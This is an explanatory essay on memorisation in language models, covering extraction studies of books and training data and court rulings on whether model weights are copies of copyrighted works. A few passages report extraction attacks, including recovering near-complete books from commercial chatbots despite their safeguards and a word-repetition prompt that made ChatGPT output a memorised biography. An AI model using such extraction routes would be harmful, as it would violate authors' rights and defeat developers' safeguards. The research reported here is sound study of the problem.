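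The length of text a model must reproduce affects how much of its apparent memorisation is guessing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights and public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it got 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones right, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only later passage the model completed turned out to have been in the training data.

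### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements for particular works come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular and obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

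For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated the calculation until the end of the book. This produced about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average probability of about 87% for each correct token. The book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

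Only about 0.6% of passages taken at random from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights. But the model's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96%. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for that book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
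|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. For most of the 200 books, coverage was below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B, though it exceeded 10% for many. Coverage also varied between models of similar size from different developers. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model, although nobody outside Alibaba and DeepSeek knows whether they trained their models on the whole book.

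To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on one Books3 title. It reproduced only famous quotations, such as passages from the King James Bible.

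Testers have to supply half the text as prompts when they extract short passages, so those passages alone don't make a readable book. However, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole of a 304-page *Harry Potter* book from the first few words of its first chapter, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

The researchers picked half of the books deliberately, so their results can't be used to estimate what fraction of all books a model has memorised. However, they show that average memorisation is a poor predictor of how much of a particular work a model has memorised. A developer could truthfully report that its model reproduces well under 1% of its training passages, even if one author finds an entire book in it and another, whose book is in the same collection, finds nothing beyond the copyright notice.

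### Newer models and deployed systems

Barmina and colleagues tested two more recent open models, OLMo 3 32B and Comma, whose complete training data they could search. Comma is especially relevant to data licences because its developers trained it on openly licensed English text. The researchers generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt and looked for stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data.

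When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 13.6% of the texts Comma generated contained a long exact match with the training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, the figure was below 1% across the models tested. With no prompt, 41% of OLMo 3's texts contained a long match. Most of the matching material was boilerplate, such as licence notices, code and templates, which will seldom concern a novelist, but code can carry its own licence conditions.

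Commercial chatbots are harder to study because outsiders cannot see their weights and the developers add safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also obtained almost the whole text of two books still in copyright from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite its safeguards.

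Most of the researchers' experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less of the text, even though they mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. The results are not a ranking of the four chatbots, because the researchers used different settings for each. All four are older than today's leading models, for which the figures may be higher or lower.

### What raises and lowers memorisation

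Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation, and *FictionalQA* (2025) calls its effect the most widely corroborated result in this research. It adds that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), doubling the number of copies of a passage more than doubles the memorisation, while models seldom memorise passages with few copies. Repeated passes through the same collection also count as repetition.

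Near-duplicates can also contribute to memorisation. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, cites research in which they contributed about 0.8 times as much as exact copies. A developer who removes only exact copies of an article may leave dozens of lightly edited versions behind.

*Position* (2025) argues that verbatim recall is an overrated risk because developers now train on huge and varied collections, mostly in few passes, and text that appears fewer than four times poses no significant privacy or copyright problem. This fits the low averages but is too reassuring as a general rule. In tests by Barmina and colleagues, 6.6% of the texts that Comma wrote without a prompt contained a long passage that occurs exactly once in its training data. Most of these passages are probably dull, and some may have near-duplicates that an exact search would miss, but Comma reproduced them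 with only one exact copy in the data.

Repetition matters especially for openly licensed data because the licence allows people to copy it. A popular Wikipedia article or piece of code is likely to appear on many websites, so a model is more likely to memorise it than an obscure text that exists in one place.

Larger models generally memorise more. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, compared three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. They found 240 extractable passages in the version with 7 billion weights, 535 in the one with 13 billion and 4,324 in the one with 70 billion. Each generation of Llama has also memorised more of particular books than earlier models of similar size, for reasons researchers do not fully understand.

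Removing duplicates before training has the clearest effect in reducing memorisation. *Merlin* reports that Katherine Lee and colleagues reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold in 2022 by deleting repeated stretches of text. The experiments with web text showed that training on a larger collection also reduces memorisation.

A developer who has trained a model on data under an unsuitable licence cannot count on removing that data by training a little longer on other material. Danish researchers continued Comma's training with a mixture that was two-thirds Danish and one-third the original data. Among texts generated from prompts taken from the original collection, the share with a long match to that collection fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%.

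### Why failed extraction does not prove absence

A test may fail because the prompt was too short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, using the same weights. For other books, longer prompts made little difference.

A test that requires an exact match can also miss near-copies, such as a passage that differs from the original only in the spacing around a dash. The 2026 study of *The Great Gatsby* allowed up to five small edits per 50 tokens and found 1,606 extra passages in the largest Llama 2 model. Four-fifths of them had no chance of appearing in their exact form under the test's settings. The usual test checks only one continuation for an exact match. On Wikipedia text, it found 0.61% of passages in OLMo 2 32B. Counting near-copies and other likely continuations raised this to 2.57%.

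With a commercial chatbot, a refusal reveals nothing about the weights, since the safeguards may be blocking text that the model could otherwise produce.

A passage may be in the weights and still be too improbable to appear in practice. In their study of extraction from first principles, Cooper and colleagues paired books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors. They took the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of the newer book, excluding quotations from older sources, as the limit of what good guessing could achieve. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

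The probability limits were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear word for word. Whether the rest counts as a copy is a legal question, and Lemley and Cooper expect courts to consider how easily a work can be extracted.

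The comparison can show that a passage is in the weights but not that it is absent, because another prompt or method may still extract a passage that scores below the limit. A data supplier can therefore sometimes prove that a model has memorised its material, but a developer who fails to extract that material can report only which attempts failed.

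## Arguments over whether weights encode works or only abstract from them

People who accept the same measurements still describe the weights differently. Some hold that a model able to recite a novel contains the novel, while others hold that the weights contain only statistics about it and that the text comes into existence when somebody prompts the model. The disagreement matters for data licences because conditions on sharing apply to the weights only if the weights contain protected material.

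### The claim that a memorised work is in the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, give the best-known argument for encoding:

1. Some models can produce a near-exact copy of a long passage from a particular training text.
2. Neither the prompt nor chance can account for the passage, so the information must be in the weights.
3. United States copyright law treats an object as a copy of a work if someone can get the work back out of it, with or without a machine.
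4. A model is therefore a copy of any work that it has memorised.

In "The Files Are in the Computer", Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the model to a computer drive that holds the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*, which is a copy of each film whatever else is on it. They argue that training makes one copy in the model, and that a user who later obtains the text makes another in the output. Their claim is limited to memorised works, and they add that such a copy may still be lawful, for instance as fair use.

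Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that weights carry information about training data but deny that this makes the weights a copy. They give the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key, which holds the same amount of information as the readable file but is arguably not a copy of the document. They also distinguish a drive that stores a file from one whose owner has deleted the file, even if an expert could still reconstruct it.

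Cooper and Grimmelmann give an example that supports the opposite view. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried papyrus scrolls and left them too fragile to unroll. Scholars have recently begun to read them with scans and machine learning, and it seems natural to say that the scrolls contained their texts all along.

Both examples concern texts that people could not read at the time. They have little bearing on Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, because the opening words, which anyone can find, are enough to make the model reproduce the book. Lemley and Cooper also obtained hundreds of pages of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from that model, nearly word for word, by giving it the first sentence. The encryption example is more persuasive for the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user would need about 10²¹ attempts to obtain.

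### Unreadable numbers

A simpler objection is that a person reading the weights would not find a sentence of any novel in them. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that JPEG, MP3 and PDF files are also long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader until a program decodes them. In 1908, the U.S. Supreme Court held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music because nobody read them like sheet music, but Congress gave composers rights over the rolls the following year.

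Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge that the comparison with a JPEG has limits. A standard program produces practically the same picture from a JPEG every time, with no input from the user except the file. A user can also list the JPEGs in a folder and open each one, whereas nobody can list the texts that a language model has memorised. The same prompt usually gives varying answers, although a user can remove the variation by setting the software always to pick the most probable token.

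These differences make a memorised work harder to find, but they don't show that it is absent. They also create a problem for developers who want to comply with licences, because those developers cannot list the works whose terms might apply to the weights.

### Training as compression

Franceschelli and colleagues reach a broader conclusion than Cooper and Grimmelmann. Training sets the weights to make the training data as probable as possible, and the more probable a text is under a model, the fewer bits it takes to encode. They infer that the weights are a compressed version of the training data. A compressed file is still a copy of the original, or an adaptation of it if the restored version differs substantially. The weights are therefore a reproduction or, more likely, a derivative work of the training data as a whole and of each item in it. Franceschelli and colleagues apply the same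 reasoning to the model's outputs, which they would treat as derivative works of the weights.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "compression". A ZIP file of a novel stores that novel, but a code can also shorten novels without storing any of them. Morse code shortens English messages by giving E, the most common letter in English, a single dot, and this works equally well for a novel finished yesterday. Lemley and Cooper similarly argue that a language model combined with a suitable coding method can shorten any text that resembles its training data, and that this does not make the model an archive of that data.

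The compression argument works for texts the model has memorised, which it can encode in far fewer bits than ordinary English of the same length, but not for texts it compresses well only because it has learned general patterns of English. Calling the weights a derivative work does not extend the argument to those texts, because an adaptation must also reproduce some of the original's expression.

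Writers on opposite sides compare training to compression. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, who said in 2022 that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file. A lawsuit against the company cites this remark as evidence of copying. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a blog post about a German ruling on song lyrics, also describes training as lossy compression, which discards detail, but concludes that the weights are not copies.

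Cooper and Grimmelmann refine the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web. They say the blur is uneven, with some parts unrecognisable and others perfectly sharp. This fits the finding that one model could reproduce nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another.

### Comparisons with training examples

A theorem about training might seem to prove that every network contains its data. Most networks learn by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that reduce the error. Pedro Domingos showed in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that the result behaves roughly like a kernel machine, a model that compares each new input with all the training examples. Its output for a new input *x* is approximately

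*f*(*x*) ≈ *b* + Σ *aᵢ* × *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*)

Here *b* is the output before any training. The similarity *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*) is large when adjustments that change the output for training example *xᵢ* also tend to change the output for *x*. The coefficient *aᵢ* reflects how wrong the model was about that example during training.

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains in its discussion of the theorem that the training samples closest to the input determine an ordinary kernel machine's response. A nearest-neighbour model also works by comparison, and it keeps all its examples. If a neural network in effect does the same, it apparently must contain its examples too.

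But the theorem also covers models that plainly do not contain their data. The best straight line through the bicycle shop's sales was 4*x* − 3. For a straight line, the similarity between two months *x* and *xᵢ* is proportional to *x* × *xᵢ* + 1, so one can write the line as a weighted sum of comparisons with months 1, 2 and 3:

4*x* − 3 = −6(1*x* + 1) − 1(2*x* + 1) + 4(3*x* + 1)

The finished line consists only of the numbers 4 and −3. Comparisons with months 10 and 20, weighted −6.4 and 3.4, add up to the same line, so nobody can recover the original months from it, let alone the sales.

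Applying Domingos's formula to a neural network requires the training examples and a record of how the weights changed during training, and the published weights file contains neither. The formula is only approximate, and its coefficients vary with the input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. The theorem describes how training examples influence a prediction, but it doesn't establish how much of each example anyone could recover from the weights.

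### Statistics about works

The main argument for abstraction rests on the rule that copyright protects expression but not facts. Training measures how words tend to go together, and such measurements are facts about works. The weights therefore hold facts about novels and articles, as Google's counts of words and phrases do. *Copyright in Formaldehyde* places the weights closer to facts and statistics than to expressive form. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, similarly writes that language models store statistical relationships instead of verbatim reproductions.

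Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a statistical pattern can have any level of detail. One pattern is that every frame of a certain video format is 3,840 pixels wide, which nobody owns. Another is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. One fact of this second kind is harmless, but enough of them together amount to the book. A table of word sequences is statistical whether or not anyone can rebuild the text from it, so calling a model's contents statistical does not settle whether they encode a work.

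A model can also learn something that copyright protects by abstracting from its training data. Haviv and colleagues show pictures of the video-game character Super Mario, generated by an image model, that as far as they know match no picture in its training data. The model has generalised from many images and learned the character. An owner can have rights in a character, so evidence that a model generalises well does not establish that it has kept only unprotected material. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. They also do not count these as memorisation, though they note that the resemblance may matter to copyright.

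Supporters of the statistics argument accept one exception to it. According to the post on Wolters Kluwer's blog, nobody can recover training items from the weights except in "pathological pockets of memorisation", which its author regards as a bug that engineers try to remove. A reader commented below the post that the feature exists whether or not the provider intends it. This seems right, because intention may affect how much blame a developer deserves, but it doesn't change what is in the file. With this exception, the argument applies only to works that the model has not memorised, and Cooper and Grimmelmann do not claim that those are in the model.

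### Works without a location

The European scholars Leistner and Antoine argue that memorisation falls outside the author's right to control reproduction because nobody can identify specific works within a model's parameters. Okoń (2025), who reports their position in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes it as a minority view and says that the opposite view prevails in German and international scholarship.

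The factual premise is correct. A single weight can contribute to the model's handling of thousands of unrelated texts, and the file has no index. But the conclusion also assumes that an object can copy a work only if some identifiable part of it corresponds to that work. The curve through the bicycle sales is a counterexample, because it returns the exact figure for each month although no single coefficient belongs to any one month. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the corresponding legal point that the definition of a copy in United States law depends on what people can get out of an object and doesn't require the work to be in any particular part of it.

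Because a memorised work has no location in the weights, a developer cannot delete it as one would delete a picture from a folder, and Lemley and Cooper think that removing it completely may be impossible. Okoń treats this as a reason for caution, and suggests that the law could limit liability to developers who intend to reproduce works or who fail to take reasonable precautions. This argument concerns how the law should deal with memorised works, and gives no reason to think that the weights do not contain them.

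### The share of the data that a model can hold

Wyczik also argues from the size of the file. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can hold about 450 megabytes, whereas its training data may take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Wyczik concludes that such models cannot store entire works verbatim.

The figures show only that a model cannot store *all* the works, since 450 megabytes can still hold many novels. Wyczik was writing about a dispute over nine songs, whose lyrics would take up perhaps 20 kilobytes uncompressed.

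The size of the file therefore supports at most a presumption about an unknown work, which evidence about a particular work can overturn. Wyczik asks courts to demand such evidence, including repeated extraction, long passages and measured probabilities. Researchers have already produced such evidence for some books.

Wyczik's test for a copy is less favourable to developers than the rest of the argument. Under this test, a copy exists only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. The normal way to use a language model is to prompt it, so a model that reproduces a work in response to a simple request would meet this condition.

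### What the prompt contributes

Haviv and colleagues object that extraction tests give the model part of the text they are trying to extract. To extract *The Great Gatsby*, for example, researchers prompted a model with passages from the book. Haviv and colleagues argue that the output combines information from the prompt and the weights, so it does not prove that the weights hold a copy. They compare such tests to experiments that reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it. The scan carries information about the picture, but the reconstruction also depends on software that contains information about what pictures usually look like.

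Cooper and Grimmelmann quote a more mocking version of the point from the economist Tyler Cowen. He says you can read today's *New York Times* off a toothpick if someone tells you exactly where to look, how to measure it and how to translate the result into English, so by that standard the toothpick company infringes copyright.

Some tests deserve this criticism. If a user pastes a famous speech into a chatbot and asks it to repeat the speech, the reply is not evidence of what the weights contain. Cooper and colleagues tried this with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 others, and the model repeated both kinds equally often. They also examined a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on a well-known remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and equally well on one that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026. The model's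 training had ended long before Brunson's remark, so in that case the prompt must have supplied the sentence.

Other tests can separate the two sources of information. If a model gives a passage the probability *p*, the number of bits needed to pick out that passage from everything else the model might write is

bits = −log₂ *p*

Suppose a model receives the opening of a chapter and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the exact sequence of the book's next 50 tokens. Specifying those tokens then takes one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. If a similar model that never saw the book receives the same opening and needs three bits per token, a reasonable figure for ordinary prose, the passage takes 150 bits and has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Because both models had the same prompt, the 149-bit difference comes from training on the book.

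The figure of 150 is only illustrative, but measured values also leave a large gap. Cooper and colleagues found limits of good guessing for Llama 3.1 70B between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which correspond to about 90 and 70 bits. Even the easiest passages to guess from unseen books therefore needed about 70 times as much information as the passage in the example.

Lemley and Cooper contrast memorisation with the digits of pi. If those digits behave like random ones, every text appears somewhere among them in coded form, but finding it requires knowing its position. A particular eight-digit number appears about once in every 100 million digits, so its position is normally a number of about eight digits too. The position of a text that takes up 1,000 digits would itself be about 1,000 digits long, so anybody who could supply it would already have as much information as the text contains. The toothpick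 works in the same way, since the instructions for measuring it contain the article.

The table compares how much information about the passage a user would have to supply in each case, beyond the opening of the chapter.

| Source of the 50-token passage | Information the user must add |
|---|---|
| A program that repeats whatever the user types | 150 bits |
| The digits of pi | About 150 bits |
| A model that never saw the book | 150 bits |
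| A model that gives the passage a probability of 0.001 | 10 bits |
| A model that gives the passage a probability of 0.5 | 1 bit |

The comparison with brain scans is weak because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, a scan needs a second system to turn it into a picture, while a language model generates the text itself. Sometimes the prompt is unrelated to the text the model generates. When researchers asked an early version of ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever, it eventually stopped and produced a near-exact copy of an online biography of the fantasy author Holly Black.

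The prompt objection becomes stronger as a passage's probability falls. To obtain a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, the user must supply 70 bits, nearly half of what would be needed if the model had not been trained on the book. At that point it is fair to say that the user and the model produce the text together.

Lemley and Cooper find the cases in between difficult. If a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, it may seem arbitrary to say that the model stores it, since nobody would say that the model stores the other 999 outputs. They answer in part that each of those outputs might have had a probability of one in 100 million, which would make the passage 100,000 times more likely than any of them. They accept that the model has memorised such a passage, but doubt that the law would call it a copy when it takes thousands of attempts to obtain.

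The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz would avoid the problem by considering only what the model produces. In a post on TechnoLlama, Guadamuz objects to describing memorised lyrics as "stored" and argues that the output is the only evidence of memorisation. That was a fair description of the German case, where the claimants could only question a chatbot, but anyone who has a model's open weights can calculate the probability of a passage without generating it. Guadamuz nevertheless accepts that a reproduction inside a model can fall within the author's ordinary reproduction right, so the disagreement with Cooper and Grimmelmann is narrower than the wording suggests.

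### Different answers for different works

The same weights can encode one work and only abstract from another. Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, as they had with the opening of *Harry Potter*. The model wrote a different story, whose narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known to his friends as Sandman Slim. Neither name was in the prompt. The model had evidently kept some facts about Richard Kadrey's novel but lost nearly all of its wording. "Statistics about works" is therefore a good description of what the weights retain from this book, but not of what they retain from *Harry Potter*.

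*Sandman Slim* is a counterexample to the claim that a model is a copy of its training data, and *Harry Potter* to the claim that models hold only abstractions. Lemley and Cooper conclude that some models contain copies of some works, but they know of no model that contains copies of all the works used to train it. Lemley has represented AI developers in copyright cases, which makes his conclusion that some models contain copies more notable.

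A useful claim about whether weights encode a work has to specify the model, the work and often the passage. It also has to specify how someone could obtain the text, because a model that reproduces a book when given its first sentence is a different case from one that produces only fragments after thousands of attempts.

However, the weights form a single file. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 articles under a share-alike licence, and the model can recite 20 of them. Whoever wrote the other 9,980 has no memorised text to point to. But the developer cannot publish the weights without also publishing whatever they contain of the 20, and cannot defend this by showing that most of the file is free of copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a 1936 ruling in which an American court rejected that kind of excuse from a plagiarist.

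## Whether courts treat model weights as a copy or a derivative work

Most copyright lawsuits over AI concern the copies that developers make for training, or the text and pictures that users receive. Lemley and Cooper observe that courts and litigants paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025. That month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, and a week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of nine song lyrics. American courts have so far dealt mainly with the claim that a model is a derivative work.

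### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA, the German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the use of nine songs' lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that simple queries were enough to make the chatbot return large parts of the lyrics verbatim. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed its claim that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong source.

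OpenAI replied that ChatGPT does not store specific texts and generates its answers probabilistically. According to RTTNews' *German court rules against OpenAI for using song lyrics without license*, the court answered that lyrics so long and complex could not be reproduced by coincidence. The simplicity of the queries also answers the objection that the prompt supplies the text, since a user who asks for a song's lyrics by title types only a few words and the model generates the lyrics.

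European Union law gives authors a right over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a court applied this right to model weights and found that a copy does not have to be directly perceptible. It is enough that the parameters encode a protected text so that simple prompts produce a largely faithful version of it, even if the encoding consists of probabilities. The court relied on extraction research for the claim that models can hold texts in this way.

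OpenAI also invoked the exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that developers could use this exception to assemble a training collection, as Wyczik notes, but not that it covers lyrics that remain in the finished model. The court read the exception as permitting temporary copies for analysis. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* adds that the judges refused to extend it by analogy because memorisation interferes with the owners' ability to exploit their works.

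This part of the ruling could matter a good deal for data licences. Suppose a company relies on the mining exception to train a model on poems under a non-commercial licence, and the model can reproduce 30 of them on request. The exception would cover the training copies but not the 30 poems in the weights. The company would need the licence for those poems, and its commercial use of them would breach the non-commercial condition even if it never published the model.

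The ruling covers only the nine lyrics. The court did not hold that GPT-4 is a copy of everything OpenAI trained it on, and a lyricist whose song the model garbles would have to prove a separate case. Wyczik and other critics think even this narrow holding stretches the meaning of reproduction too far.

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) appeared in August 2026, and no decision has been reported since.

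### Melodies in a music generator

The same chamber of the Munich court extended its reasoning from text to music on 31 July 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from short descriptions, over six musical works. According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the disputed songs resulted mainly from GEMA's own prompts. The judges disagreed, because fairly simple prompts had repeatedly produced lyrics and melodies identical or very similar to the originals. In their view, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the works continue to exist within the model through systematic memorisation.

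"Very similar" is a looser standard than the exact 50-token matches that researchers count. A melody can be recognisable in another key or with some notes changed, so a court has to decide which features are protected and whether they are still present. The Munich judges did this musicological analysis themselves, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. An extraction test that looks only for exact matches may find less copying in a model than a court would.

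*German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. An MP3 file permanently discards part of a recording but is still a copy. The comparison answers the argument that a model is not a copy because training loses information, at least for songs that listeners can still recognise in the model's output.

According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the judgment prohibits four acts: copying the works for training in the United States, reproducing them in Germany through memorisation in the model, communicating them to the public by offering the model, and reproducing and communicating them through its outputs. The second and third concern the model itself, regardless of what users receive from it.

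PPC Land reports that Suno must stop storing the six works "as parameters or other data structures" inside the model. A filter that blocks the songs in outputs might not satisfy that order, since the works would still be in the weights. Suno can't delete them from the weights directly, because a memorised work has no identifiable place in the file. It may have to train a new model without the six works or stop offering the current one in Germany.

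The prohibition on offering the model also matters for licence conditions, such as attribution, that apply only when somebody shares a work publicly. In the Munich court's view, a company can communicate a memorised song to the public by offering the model that contains it. Whether that counts as sharing under a particular licence depends on the licence's definition.

The Suno judgment is not independent support for the OpenAI ruling, because the same chamber decided both cases. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that the Suno judgment is also not final.

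### The Court of Justice of the European Union

The Munich judges in the OpenAI case saw no need to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret EU law. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that they considered the existing case law on reproduction clear enough to apply to language models. The judges noted that a Hungarian case already before the Court, *Like Company v Google*, would clarify the questions of interpretation.

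Like Company's case against Google may not clarify whether model weights are a copy or a derivative work. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that the chatbot then reproduced them in its answers. The Budapest court asked whether training on press articles reproduces them and whether the mining exception permits it. It also asked two questions about the chatbot's answers.

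Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General independently proposes a solution to the judges, who are free to reject it. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his advice. He thinks the judges should decline to answer the training questions because nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers.

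Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training at length and separates the stages up to and including training from "The trained model in itself". Both parts come under a heading which states that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. The copies made during training would be enough to justify that heading, so it does not settle whether a finished model is a copy of a work. The Court's press release gives Szpunar's view that the mining exception generally permits training, but does not address whether the finished model is a copy.

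Szpunar's discussion of the trained model is not binding and falls in the part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical. He warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. If the judges follow his advice, they will decide the case on the chatbot's answers and leave the status of weights open. MME expects that OpenAI's appeal could eventually bring the issue to the Court.

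*Like Company* also shows why an output is not always evidence about weights. Gemini can fetch articles from the web while it answers a question, so a paragraph it repeats may have come from the publisher's website rather than from anything the model memorised. A claimant who wants to prove that a work is in the weights has to rule this out.

### Photographs and Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from descriptions. There was evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's photographs, probably in the United States, but by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty abandoned its claims about training and outputs, and that its database right claim ended as a result. The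 High Court therefore did not decide whether training on somebody's photographs infringes copyright, or whether a model can take a substantial part of a protected database.

The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in infringing copies, even if someone else made them. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an article on a legal directory's website, sets out the rules from the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Nobody may import an "article" into the United Kingdom, or deal in it, if they know or have reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad, such as a pirated paperback, counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

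Stability replied that only a physical object can be an article, and that an article cannot be an infringing copy if it does not contain a copy. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the first argument, accepting that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). She also found that downloads of the weights in the United Kingdom amounted to importation, and that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge if the model had been an infringing copy. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* lists these findings, which are unfavourable to anyone who distributes a model that does contain copies.

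But the judge accepted Stability's other argument, and that decided the claim. An earlier English case had treated a games console's memory chip as an infringing copy while it held a copied game. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026), the evidence showed that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored an infringing copy. Training had altered the weights by exposing them to the photographs, but the judge did not think this was enough to make them an infringing copy.

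At trial, Getty acknowledged that the model's weights do not store the photographs. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) describes Stability as arguing that nobody could reproduce them from the model either. Researchers had already extracted some training pictures from diffusion models in 2023. The judgment is therefore weak evidence about what image models in general contain, since a claimant whose photograph had been memorised would have no reason to make Getty's concession.

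### Whether an infringing copy must contain a copy

Getty's remaining argument does not depend on memorisation at all. The law firm Wiggin (2025) sets it out, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Stability copied the photographs in order to make the weights.
2. If Stability had done this in the United Kingdom, making the weights would have infringed copyright.
3. The Act defines an infringing copy by whether making the article would have infringed, and does not mention what the article contains.
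4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, even if no photograph is left in them.

This reading would close a gap that otherwise lets a developer make unlicensed copies in a country that tolerates them and sell the resulting model in Britain, where the same training might have been unlawful.

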